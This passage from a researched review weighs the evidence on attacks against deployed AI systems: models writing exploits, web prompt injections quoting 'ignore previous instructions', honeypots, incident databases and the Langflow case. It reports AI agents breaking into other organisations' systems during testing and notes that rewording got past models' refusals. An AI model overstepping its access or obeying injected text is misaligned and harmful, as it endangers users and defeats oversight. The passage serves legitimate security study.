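| Harder exploit | 93% | 6 of 8 |

In its summary of the 2026 round, Forescout contrasts a 93% failure rate in 2025 with half of the models succeeding in 2026, but the 2025 figure is for the harder task and the 2026 figure is for the easier one. The improvement on each task is smaller, and part of it comes from the choice of models. The first round included many weak models, some advertised on criminal forums, while the second concentrated on successors to the best performers and on models with good scores elsewhere.

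The more important change is how much help the models needed. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro needed a researcher's guidance to build both exploits. In 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and the open-source Kimi K2.5 built both on their own from simple prompts. Gemini 3 Pro, also working alone, failed the harder task, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had completed with help. Forescout thinks it may have failed because of small errors that a person would have corrected.

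Forescout's researchers wrote prompts in the style of an inexperienced attacker, and Forescout concludes from the results that the best models are now accessible to such attackers. No inexperienced attackers took part, and the tasks started from vulnerable programs rather than published reports. Forescout also asked the models to find serious flaws in OpenNDS, a program used on Wi-Fi access points, and every model reported at least one that was false or not exploitable. A published report would spare a novice the days they might waste on such a mistake.

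Even during the first round, Forescout reports, tasks that were difficult in February 2025 had become more feasible by April with the latest models. This suggests that an estimate of what attackers can do with AI may be out of date within months, though it doesn't show how many more people can carry out attacks.

If AI tools can turn descriptions into exploits, more people can use a disclosure, and Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone extends to less skilled attackers. How far it extends depends partly on whether the tools refuse to help. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex refused both of Forescout's exploit tasks. In Chen and colleagues' early tests, GPT-5 refused more than 82% of requests for exploits, but GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 refused fewer than 10% after small changes to the wording. Attackers can also switch to models that anyone can download and run without vendor monitoring.

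Shared tools also change how to interpret an average. The benchmarks measure the share of flaws that one agent can exploit, whereas *a* in the worked illustration above was the share of attackers without the knowledge who could use a finding if someone published it. If most attackers rely on the same few agents, nearly all of them will be able to use a report that those agents can follow. When the agents fail, only attackers with skill of their own will succeed. A success rate of 51% across many flaws is then a poor guide to how many attackers could exploit any particular one. A researcher could instead test a draft report on the leading agents before publishing it, which would cost a few dollars at CVE-GENIE's prices. A failure would be reassuring only until better agents came out.

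### The trial that appears to be missing

None of these experiments compared human attackers with different levels of skill. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports on a human novice who used an AI agent to attempt the challenges from an earlier security contest, and compares the novice's results with those of the contest's 29 participants. One novice is too few to estimate a success rate, and the study didn't assign the tool at random or vary what people knew about a weakness. No published trial appears to have given people different amounts of detail about a weakness in an AI system and measured how well they did.

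Experiments on disclosure could follow the design of a randomised biology trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. The trial compared novices in a laboratory who had help from AI with a control group, and it judged the result on one main outcome, called a primary endpoint. The interval around the estimated effect was wide, so the trial left considerable uncertainty even about the AI models it tested, which dated from mid-2025 and were no longer the newest.

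A trial of disclosure could recruit novices, working programmers and professional security testers. Within each group, the organisers would randomly assign people to one of three levels of detail. Some would get no disclosure and learn only what the target system does and what they have to make it do. Others would also get a summary like a public advisory, naming the affected feature and the kind of weakness. The rest would get a full report with every step and the exact text that worked. Everyone would have the same AI tools, and the organisers would record their versions because the results would depend on them.

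The target could be a private copy of an AI assistant holding invented files. The main outcome might be whether the participant extracts a particular file within eight hours, as checked by a program. The organisers should count success by any route, but also record whether the participant used the weakness in the report, since *CVE-Bench* showed that the two can differ. They should also measure the time and money spent. Average time to success could mislead because it leaves out participants who fail. A full report might help slow novices succeed, which could raise the average even though the report helped them. Measuring the share of each group that has succeeded by the end of each hour avoids this problem.

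If the Goldilocks theory is right, the summary should help professionals most, while novices should need the full report. That result would show researchers whom they hold back when they omit the exact text, as Rehberger did.

The trial would have to be large. Suppose 2 of 50 people succeed with no notice and 10 of 50 succeed with the full report. The report then adds 16 percentage points to the success rate, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 28. If 10% of would-be attackers already know of the weakness, the formula in the theory section implies that a mitigation would have to stop a share of attackers somewhere between 25% and 72%, which is too wide a range to settle most decisions. With 400 people at each level and the same success rates, the range narrows to between 51% and 65%.

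Three skill groups at three levels of detail would then need 3,600 people. The organisers could reduce this number by giving each participant several weaknesses and varying the level of detail between them. With eight weaknesses each, 450 people would make 3,600 attempts, and that is close to the 464 players in Gray Swan's later contest. The trial might need somewhat more people, because one person's attempts are not independent. Using several weaknesses would also make the result depend less on the peculiarities of any one.

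*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) discusses similar problems. It says a truly representative group of participants is probably impossible and recommends recording participants' individual characteristics. It also warns that AI systems change during the weeks to months that ethical review, the experiments and the analysis can take. Organisers could partly deal with this by reusing the target and reports in a smaller trial whenever much better tools appear.

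### Whether it would be ethical to run

Participants who receive the full report could use the attack outside the trial or pass it on, and novices would leave with skills they didn't have before. In medical trials, the worry is usually that the control group misses a useful treatment.

The safest weaknesses to use would be those that a vendor has repaired but never described in public. The organisers would first have to check them against other companies' products, since attacks from the red-teaming contests often worked on several models. They would also need the vendor's cooperation, which could give the vendor influence over what they publish, so both sides should agree on the terms of publication before the trial begins. The results might not apply to weaknesses that vendors can only mitigate, because those that are easy to repair may also be unusually easy or hard to exploit.

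Publishing the results of these experiments would carry less risk than publishing the reports, because knowing that novices need the exact text doesn't help criminals get it. Fang and colleagues published their success rates but withheld the instructions they gave their agent. Liang and colleagues also published their success rates but left reusable attack text out of their paper.

The organisers could limit the human trial further by testing agents first. If freely available agents can already exploit a weakness from the summary alone, there is less reason to ask hundreds of novices to try the full report. People would still be needed where the agents fail, because an attacker's own skill matters most in those cases. The participants would be volunteers, so the trial could show what people of a given skill can do with a report, but not how many criminals have that skill or would use it.

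## Observation of attacks on deployed AI systems

Researchers have to watch real attackers to learn which attacks criminals choose to make. They have looked for attacks in the records of security products, on public web pages and on decoy servers. Companies that run AI models also monitor their own users and publish some of what they see.

### Cheap evasion of working classifiers

Security products have long used machine learning to recognise spam, phishing pages and malware, and criminals have a reason to fool them. If attackers used the mathematical evasion methods described in research papers, attacks on these products would be a likely place to find those methods. Many of them compute *gradients*, which measure how a model's output would change in response to a small change in each part of its input.

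For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, and found no incident that stemmed from such a method. They then obtained data from a cybersecurity company whose phishing detector uses deep learning. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to sort by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers examined a small number of the others and found tricks that phishers had used for decades. The paper's website has screenshots of 100 evasive pages.

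The sample contains only pages that left the detector uncertain. A page that fooled the detector completely would have received a confident verdict of "harmless", and no expert would have looked at it, so the most successful gradient attacks would be missing from the data. The case is good evidence that simple tricks trouble a commercial detector, but weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones. Apruzzese and colleagues end their slides by asking whether real attackers compute gradients, and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

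The second case, Facebook's spam detection, suggests why attackers might not bother. The system has several layers, each mixing machine learning with other methods. The first layers block attacks that rely on volume, such as sending thousands of slightly different messages to see which get through. Few messages reach the deep-learning model at the bottom, so an attack that beats it in a laboratory may never reach it at Facebook. A spammer has to get past every layer, and gets little feedback about any of them because the system delays its verdict.

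The third case was a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually judge an attack by the number of queries it needs, but a criminal who pays for labour might well prefer the third-placed team's method. Of the 88 papers on attacking machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues found at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted people's time.

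Later work on intrusion detection, which looks for attacks in network traffic, has not produced a counterexample. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, tested about 2,200 versions of a detector against gradient attacks. They gave the attacker full access to the model, which they acknowledged was highly unrealistic. They cite Apruzzese and colleagues' statement that there is no concrete evidence of anyone doing this in practice. They repeat this 2023 finding without a new search, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

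*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, a review by the same researchers, gives another reason to expect few such attacks. Outsiders can't see an intrusion detector's verdicts, so they can't tell which changes are helping. They can still alter their traffic blindly or practise on a substitute model. The review's experiments indicate that regularly retraining the detector makes gradient attacks less effective. These arguments depend on the attacker having limited access, so they apply less well to a product that an attacker can buy and test at home.

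Attackers can also be sophisticated without using mathematics. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied messages that employees of five companies reported over ten months, all of which had passed every layer of the company's security. To investigate them, the researchers had to build a tool that could defeat cloaking, in which a website shows its real content only to visitors who look like victims. Unlike the phishing detector's sample, this one includes messages that evaded the software completely, but it leaves out those that also fooled the employees.

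The claim that "real attackers don't compute gradients" also means less for defenders than it may seem to, because an attacker may be able to exploit the same weakness without them. In their test of Gmail's file classifier, Nasr and colleagues point out that an attacker could make random changes to a file and keep whichever worked best. Someone who later examined the file might be unable to tell whether the attacker had used this cruder search or computed gradients.

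### Injections on public web pages

Prompt injection is in one way easier to observe, because an attacker targeting AI assistants that browse the web has to put the instructions on a page, where researchers can also find them. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as "ignore previous instructions", and found 27,860 matches. After reviewing the matches, some of them in groups, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million.

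The researchers found another 3,312 injections through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet servers. These can't be used to estimate how common injections are, because the researchers retrieved only pages that matched a phrase. The table shows what all 15,387 injections appeared to be for. Its numbers add up to more than 15,387 because some injections had several aims. A host is roughly one website.

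| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system or spoiling its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal data or copyrighted content | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Revealing that a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
| Overriding instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, website or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

Only 13 injections tried to steal data, and nine of those asked the model to reveal its *system prompt*, the developer's standing instructions. Another 157 contained destructive commands, such as one to delete a database, and were counted under disruption.

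Khodayari and colleagues classify disruptive injections as offensive, but the people responsible may have seen them as self-defence. A typical one tells the AI system to return random numbers, which would corrupt the data collected by a bot copying the site. Of the 2,042 hosts in total, at least 1,617 must have had both a disruptive injection and one meant to protect content. In the Common Crawl data, the sites' own operators had placed 81% of the injections. Much of this activity looks like a dispute between website owners and the companies that harvest their pages.

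The number of injections is also a poor measure of how many people are behind them. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections. One template, which asks for a story, appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. Another appeared on 1,018 hosts, with about one page on each, and may well have a single origin.

In April 2026 Google published the results of its own search of Common Crawl, whose monthly editions contain two to three billion pages. It found harmless pranks, helpful guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote businesses, and attempts to keep AI systems away. One site tried to lure them to a page that never finishes loading. Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and several sites with commands to delete the user's files. It thought most of these malicious cases were experiments or pranks by individual website authors,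 but it didn't publish a count for any category.

Google saw no significant use of the data-stealing prompts that security researchers published in 2025, and inferred that attackers had not yet put this research into practice on a large scale. This is Google's most useful observation for disclosure decisions, because it is some evidence that publication had not led to widespread copying, at least on web pages. But the attacks on Claude and Copilot described earlier arrived in documents and emails, which Common Crawl doesn't collect, so Google's search would have missed criminals who copied those attacks and sent them to victims in the same way.

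Security companies describe a more serious threat. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, argued in March 2026 that attackers were already using injections in real attacks. Its clearest case is a page advertising military glasses at a fake discount, with invented customer comments. The page contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI system approve the advertisement. This seems unlikely to be a prank, but Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on a deployed ad checker.

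The security firm Zscaler documented a payment scam posing as software documentation and a fake cryptocurrency service, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. In both cases, the attackers manipulated search results to make AI agents more likely to find the pages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that another firm, Forcepoint, found ten prompt injections with aims such as committing fraud, destroying data and stealing access keys.

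These cases show that some criminals attempt prompt injection, but not how many. Unit 42 reports that 28.6% of the injections it saw were meant to produce irrelevant output and 14.2% to destroy data, but it doesn't say how many it saw in total. The report's text gives 9.5% for attempts to get past content moderation, while its chart gives 5.5%. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against these attacks and so has a reason to emphasise the serious ones.

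Unit 42 judges severity by the harm an instruction would cause if an AI system obeyed it. By that standard, a hidden comment saying "delete your database" is critical, even if its author meant it as a joke. In another of its cases, a page selling running shoes had an instruction for AI agents to buy a pair immediately to avoid failing a test. The mention of a test might be a thief's pretext, or the page might really have been somebody's test. Researchers can't tell which from the wording alone, and in most cases they have little else to go on.

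### How often the injections work, and who meets them

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections worked by asking 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of them, with each page presented in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. Small models that received only the page's plain text followed it in 8% of trials. Removing the page's formatting also removes the signs that a passage was hidden from human readers, so the injection looks like ordinary content. In six trials, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

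Some of the low rates are misleading. When models received the full response from the web server, they followed only 0.2% of injections, but about a quarter of those trials ended in an error because the input was too long for some of the models. The test also involved only summaries, so it can't show what an agent with access to email or payments would have done. The injections were mostly fixed phrases and showed no sign of the patient work that contest players put into theirs.

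Estimating the harm also requires knowing how many AI assistants read these pages, and nobody has published that number. Even with a success rate of 1%, an injection could matter on a page that a search assistant reads thousands of times a day. Injections were less common on the 10,000 most popular sites, and most common on those ranked between 100,000th and millionth.

### Why most alarms are false

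Searching for something this rare produces many false alarms, even with a good detector. Suppose a detector catches 90% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages. Someone runs it on 10 million pages, 100 of which contain an injection. The detector finds 90 of them and also flags about 100,000 harmless pages. Fewer than one alarm in a thousand is real, although the detector classifies 99% of pages correctly. A reviewer who spent a minute on each alarm would need nearly 1,700 hours, or about ten months of full-time work.

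Subtracting the expected number of false alarms would not give a usable count either. If the detector actually flagged 1.01% of harmless pages instead of 1%, there would be 1,000 more false alarms, eleven times the number of real injections it found.

Running a second detector with the same error rates on the flagged pages would cut the false alarms to about 1,000 and keep 81 real injections, if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. But both detectors are likely to misjudge the same pages. Google found that most matches in a simple search came from harmless material, such as research papers and blog posts that quote injections to explain them. It therefore used an AI model to judge whether the suspicious text belonged to the page's subject, and had people check the results.

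Khodayari and colleagues' list of phrases raised far fewer false alarms than the imaginary detector. It wrongly flagged only about one page in 112,000, so nearly half of the flagged pages contained a real injection. But the list matches only known wording, and nobody knows what share of injections such a search misses. It can overlook injections in other languages, in images or in unfamiliar words. A site can also show its injection only to AI agents and show Common Crawl something harmless. Khodayari and colleagues therefore call their count a lower bound. The count is most likely to miss injections by attackers who took care to avoid detection, and those attackers may also be the most dangerous.

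Comparing two searches could give a rough estimate of how many injections both missed. For example, if one search finds 100 injections, another finds 80, and 40 appear in both, then the second search caught 40% of the first one's injections. If it also caught 40% of all injections, there are about 200 in total, and both searches missed about 60. For the two searches of Common Crawl, this method would probably give too low a figure, because both started from phrases like "ignore previous instructions" and so would tend to miss the same injections.

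Trends are also difficult to interpret without counts. Google reports that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. If that was a rise from 25 to 33, it could easily be chance, but a rise from 2,500 to 3,300 is much less likely to be. Even the larger rise might come from a few site owners copying one template onto more pages.

### Decoy servers

A *honeypot* is a decoy computer that records what people try to do to it. It has no legitimate users, so researchers don't have to separate attacks from ordinary visits. In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) built a honeypot that imitates Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own computer. Ollama doesn't ask for a password by default, so anyone who finds an exposed server can use it. The researchers ran four decoys for 84 days from June to September 2026, two on a commercial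 cloud service and two on a university network.

The decoys recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses. Most came from automated programs that searched for servers and listed the models on them. Some visitors tried to break into the computer, install cryptocurrency-mining software, tamper with the models, or use up the server's resources. Others attempted prompt injection, or tried to extract information or get the model to use tools as an agent would. Many of the prompts only asked the model to repeat a phrase or do a sum, which someone might do to check that a server works before using it for free.

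Much of the observed activity is ordinary computer crime aimed at a new kind of server. Someone who breaks into an AI server to mine cryptocurrency wants its computing power and has no interest in the model on it. Such attacks show that criminals notice exposed AI servers, but are poor evidence about who can manipulate a language model.

The total number of requests is also a poor guide to the number of attackers. One address sent 63,690 requests, more than a fifth of the total, while the median address sent two or three. One person can use many addresses, and some addresses belong to companies that scan the internet for research. *InferD* (2026), which describes a similar decoy that ran for eight weeks on one server, reports that known scanning services were a substantial share of its visitors. Many other visitors sent one request and never returned. The paper presents these results as a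 test of the decoy and draws no conclusions from them about attacks in general.

Visits to a few decoys don't reveal how many real servers are at risk. Elzer and colleagues cite a Shodan search that found nearly 20,000 exposed Ollama servers and another team that observed 152,137 over 362 days. The second figure is cumulative, so it includes servers that were online only briefly and may count some twice if their addresses changed. Neither figure shows how many of the servers held anything worth stealing.

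A decoy can also fail to hold an attacker's interest. Elzer and colleagues' decoys did not use a language model. Two gave only stock replies, and the other two could also repeat a phrase, do simple arithmetic and answer some common prompts. An attacker who asked anything harder might have realised this and left before revealing a more advanced method. An attacker who wants a particular company's files has no reason to visit a decoy. Because nobody uses a decoy to read email, it can't record an attack like EchoLeak.

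Honeypots are better suited to measuring how attackers respond to a disclosure, because they are already recording when it comes out. Researchers could count attempts to exploit a particular weakness in the months before and after its publication, and compare the change with attempts on older weaknesses in case attacks were increasing generally. They would have to exclude known scanning services, which may start checking for a new weakness as soon as it is published. This method would work best for flaws in server software, where an attempt has a recognisable form.

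### What only the provider can see

The company that runs a hosted model is in the best position to observe attacks on it. If the company keeps the records and is allowed to search them, it can see what the model read and did next, which attempts failed, and whether the same account kept trying. It sees much less of what happens afterwards, such as whether a thief used the stolen files, and nothing of what people do with models they run on their own computers.

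OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports based on this kind of access, but the reports mostly cover criminals who use AI to attack other targets. Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem* mentions scammers who used ChatGPT for phishing, and a case at Anthropic in which AI agents carried out an attack with little human involvement. Forrester concludes from such reports that attackers use AI to speed up familiar methods, and seldom to invent new kinds of attack.

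Using a model to write a fraudulent email is not an attack on the model, but jailbreaking the model so that it will help is. A report on such a case could show which jailbreaks criminals use and how long they take, but only if it describes the jailbreak as well as the resulting crime. Reports on criminals' use of AI are still indirectly relevant to disclosure, because they show that some criminals already work with AI agents.

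Others can repeat Google's search for injections because it used a public archive, but they have no such way to check Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited EchoLeak. However, Google's post has no figures for how often injections reached Gemini, the company's own model, while it was working for users.

### Intelligence or marketing

According to Forrester, some security professionals treat providers' reports as a chance to learn, while others dismiss them as marketing noise. Forrester partly agrees with the sceptics and says, "It is marketing". Companies hesitate to adopt AI they don't trust, so a provider gains by showing that it detected an attack, stopped it and added protections.

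That motive probably affects which cases providers publish more than whether those cases are real. A provider has little reason to publish an attack that it failed to notice for a year. Suppose it catches 50 criminal groups and describes the five most interesting ones. Readers would see the same report whether 60 groups had been active or 1,000, so they couldn't tell how common such attacks are or how good the provider is at catching them.

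Forrester's main counterargument is that only the providers can see this activity, so the public would have no evidence of it without their reports. It adds that security companies usually reveal their own breaches only when forced to, and that the AI companies' openness puts pressure on others to follow. In Forrester's view, security teams that dismiss the reports as hype may be unprepared for attacks that have already begun.

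Both sides can be right, because they judge the reports for different purposes. A detailed account of one attack is useful evidence that such attacks occur, even if the company published it to win customers. It is weak evidence of how often they occur, and a provider's silence is even weaker evidence that they don't occur. Readers have interests too. Forrester suggests that security managers use the reports to argue for bigger budgets, which gives those managers a reason to accept alarming accounts.

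Readers can check some kinds of report more easily than others. Unit 42 listed the websites it had found, and Elzer and colleagues released their decoy's code and a version of their data with identities obscured. A provider can't publish its customers' conversations in the same way, but it could say how many accounts it examined, how it chose them, and how many cases it found but left out, or let an independent auditor inspect the records.

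Providers could also help with individual disclosure decisions. When a researcher privately reports an attack, the provider can search its earlier records for the same behaviour, such as an assistant sending files to an account that doesn't belong to the user. Finding it would show that someone else already had the attack, which strengthens the case for warning users. Finding nothing would be weaker evidence that nobody else had it, since the records might be incomplete or an attacker might have used another route. If the provider explained what it had searched for and how far back, the researcher would have some basis for estimating how many attackers already knew about the attack.

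## Incident databases and case reports

When a victim, vendor or journalist makes an attack public, it may be recorded in a database open to anyone. Researchers who want to know how often people attack AI systems can use four main collections, which serve different purposes.

| Collection | What it holds | Where entries come from | What qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Harm involving AI, mostly failures and misuse | Public reports | Someone has reported the harm publicly |
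| MITRE ATLAS | Techniques for attacking AI, with case studies | MITRE, an American non-profit, and outside contributors | An attack on an AI system, including attacks by researchers |
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Incidents that caused harm, and hazards that could | News coverage, with AI-generated summaries | An article links AI to harm or to a risk of harm |
| CVE list | Publicly disclosed vulnerabilities | Vendors and researchers | A flaw in an identifiable product, whether or not anyone has exploited it |

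An entry in one of these collections does not have to describe a specific attack. The monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has an entry titled *Global Surge in Cyber Attacks Linked to GenAI Data Exposure and Ransomware* (2026), which covers a worldwide rise in cyberattacks during July 2026. It qualified because a news article described companies' use of generative AI as raising the risk of leaks and attacks. The entry counts towards the total even though its summary mentions no particular attacker or victim.

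### The near-empty records of 2022

In September 2022 these collections held almost no malicious attacks of the kinds that researchers study. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), a report on a workshop of experts from industry, universities and government, counted only four incidents labelled "deliberate or expected" in the AI Incident Database. Only one clearly matched a known type of attack, data poisoning, which affected image results for the phrase "Jewish baby stroller". In another, someone manipulated trading algorithms before the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010, perhaps without intending the crash. The other two were a blockchain security problem and a deepfake made to warn the public about deepfakes.

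Again, only one of the 15 case studies in ATLAS resembled a real attack of a standard type. In that case, Twitter users taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations there, to post racist messages. The CVE list had only one entry about a machine-learning model, the spam filter of the email-security company Proofpoint. An attacker could copy the filter by studying its outputs, then use the copy to work out how to get spam past the original.

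These counts reflect what gets recorded more than what attackers do. Musser and colleagues think ATLAS probably undercounts real attacks severely, because companies don't want to draw attention to them. Many security teams also lacked the machine-learning expertise to recognise such an attack. A product's owner generally decides what counts as a vulnerability in it for CVE, so disputes like those over Claude affect that list too. Soon after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, its users were working together on jailbreaks. Those were deliberate attacks on a deployed model, but an ordinary jailbreak seldom leaves a victim with a reason to report it.

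### Attacks billed as real

Even the few cases in these collections may be less real than they sound. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, re-examined eight attacks that others had presented as practical or real, most of them from ATLAS. They counted an attack as real-world only if it happened outside academia, the target organisation didn't want it, and the attacker intended harm. They also listed six problems that make a case less realistic or less worrying.

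| Problem | Cases that had it |
|---|---|
| The attacker had an easier way to reach the same goal | A patterned patch on a hat that confuses face recognition |
| The attack would not achieve a realistic attacker's goal | The hat; copying a translation model; evading Proofpoint's spam filter; fooling a voice-recognition system |
| Ordinary measures outside machine learning would largely prevent it | The voice-recognition attack; a tax fraud in China |
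| Academics tested it on tidy data and ignored the rest of the system | The hat; the translation model; the voice-recognition attack |
| Academics attacked a realistic or working system without malice | The translation model |
| An outsider disclosed the weakness and the victim dealt with it, with no confirmed attack | The spam filter; evading the antivirus product Cylance; a leak of a face-recognition company's data and code |

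The eighth case had none of these problems. In 2011 Google accused Microsoft of copying its search results for Bing. Microsoft denied it, and such copying would not have required machine learning. In the tax fraud, the only plain crime among the eight, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a face-recognition check and obtained $77 million with false invoices.

The tax fraud also shows a weakness in the list of problems, because an attack can be real even if the defender could easily have prevented it. Fingerprints or in-person registration might well have stopped the criminals, as Raff and colleagues suggest, but the criminals still stole the money.

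Raff and colleagues left Tay out because people had manipulated it by hand rather than with an algorithm. Musser and colleagues had counted Tay as the only real attack in ATLAS, so the number of real attacks in the database is one or zero, depending on whether an attack has to be automated. Raff and colleagues' rule would also exclude any recent prompt injection that a criminal wrote by hand.

Whether a defence is worth using depends on how often attacks happen. Raff and colleagues compare an ordinary model with one trained to resist attacks, which usually makes more mistakes on inputs that aren't attacks. Suppose the ordinary model has accuracy A, and a share p of its inputs are attacks, all of which succeed. The resistant model loses z in accuracy but handles attacks as well as it handles everything else. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the resistant model is better when z is less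 than pA. If A is 95% and 1% of inputs are attacks, the resistant model is better when it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, that limit falls to about a hundredth of a point.

Raff and colleagues had no measurements of p, so they estimated it from their own judgement. For data poisoning, for example, they set it near zero. They also recommend that companies check a random sample of their models' decisions by hand, which would give each company its own estimate of p. If 3,000 randomly chosen inputs include no attacks, the true share of attacks is probably below 0.1%, provided the people checking can recognise an attack.

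### What the newer counts add

The totals have grown greatly since 2022. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) charts a rising number of AI incidents, many of them involving language models and agents. The chart combines the OECD's monitor with Guilherme Jr's dataset *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* (2026), which has 7,725 entries according to an announcement of the dataset.

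The rise from one malicious incident to thousands of entries mostly reflects what the compilers accept. Guilherme Jr's dataset covers "real-world and research incidents", so it can include laboratory demonstrations. It can also include deepfakes, which needn't involve an attack on an AI system. Each entry has one of three quality labels, one of which is "auto". Pustozerova and colleagues write that documented attacks on working AI systems remain relatively few. They add that attackers overwhelmingly prefer cheaper methods such as phishing, but one of the two studies they cite for this is Apruzzese and colleagues' 2023 paper, so their claim is only partly independent support for that paper's conclusion.

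The CVE list has also grown, with 29 entries tagged as prompt injection by November 2026, according to CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page from Luxembourg's centre for responding to computer incidents. The newest entry concerns a chat assistant that reveals its hidden instructions to users who ask in the right way. Its record lists exploitation as "poc", meaning only a proof of concept is known. The count excludes any prompt injection filed under another tag and does not show how many of the 29 flaws attackers have used.

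CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities is more informative because it requires evidence of an attack. Several recent entries concern Langflow, an open-source program for building AI agents by connecting blocks on a screen. In May 2025 CISA warned that attackers were exploiting one Langflow flaw, and in March 2026 it added another to the catalogue. A third followed in May 2026, according to GajShield's *CISA Adds Exploited Langflow and Trend Micro Apex One Vulnerabilities to KEV*, and a fourth in August, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026). In September CISA added flaws in LiteLLM, which connects programs to language models, and in Kestra and Starlette, which are more general tools. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) presents these additions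 as part of a rise in attacks on AI infrastructure.

All four Langflow flaws are ordinary software bugs. Three let an outsider run code on the server, and the fourth is a failure to check where a request comes from. An attacker can use any of them without fooling a model. They are good evidence that criminals attack the software around AI models, but they can't show whether criminals also attack the models themselves. The catalogue's entry rules would exclude many attacks on models.

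### Three kinds of event under one name

News reports and databases often count three different things as attacks on AI. The first is a researcher's demonstration. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026), for example, reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four ways within ten days in July 2026. The second is the criminal use of an ordinary bug in an AI product, as with Langflow. The third is the malicious use of a weakness specific to AI, such as a model's tendency to obey text it reads. Only the third shows directly that attackers have adopted methods from research on AI attacks.

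Attacks on AI systems are easily mixed with other events, as in a summary by OWASP, a foundation that works on software security. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* describes the three incidents that the summary highlighted for the third quarter of 2026. In two of them, AI agents broke into other organisations' systems while the agents' developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, were testing them. No outside criminal had manipulated the agents, so these incidents are evidence about what agents may do, not about people who attack AI.

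The remaining incident was criminal but hard to classify. In May and June, two waves of self-spreading malware infected software packages that developers download. The first wave reached more than 170 packages and compromised the devices of two OpenAI employees, which the company confirmed. The malware also exploited the configuration files of AI coding assistants, including Claude Code and Cursor, to keep running. It is unclear from SC Media's account whether those files started a program directly, which would make this ordinary malware in a new location, or contained instructions that a model then followed, which would make it prompt injection.

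Intent can be equally unclear. In December 2026 Alibaba Cloud said it would stop sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The company described the prompts as a measure against abuse. This is a rare case of prompt injection against real agents that the company responsible has acknowledged. But it would count as a real-world attack under Raff and colleagues' test only if Alibaba meant harm.

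### Langflow, March 2026

The exploitation of the Langflow flaw in March 2026 is the best-documented recent case of attackers using published information about an AI product. The project posted a detailed advisory on 17 March. According to Techzine's *Langflow RCE flaw exploited within hours, CISA warns*, the security company Sysdig saw attackers searching for vulnerable servers about 20 hours later. Although nobody had published exploit code, they were exploiting the flaw within 21 hours and collecting data after 24.

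Attackers probably learned of the flaw from the advisory, since they acted so soon after it appeared. Help Net Security's *CISA sounds alarm on Langflow RCE, Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) mentions that they could instead have found it as the researcher who reported it did, by studying the fix for the flaw that attackers exploited in 2025. Or they might already have had the exploit and stopped hiding it once the flaw was public.

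The answers to the other four questions about attacker capacity all favoured the attackers. They could reach any internet-exposed Langflow server without a password. The exploit took a single web request, so it required only moderate skill, and trying it on many servers took almost no resources. A successful attack gave them keys and passwords to connected databases. Lack of knowledge was therefore probably the main obstacle, and the advisory removed it.

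The reports don't include how many servers the attackers broke into or whether there was one group or several. They also don't establish whether the attackers used AI to write the exploit, though Ullah and colleagues' experiments suggest that it would have been feasible. The case can't show what a vaguer advisory would have achieved, because attackers could still have compared the repaired code with the old version.

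### A planted file of instructions

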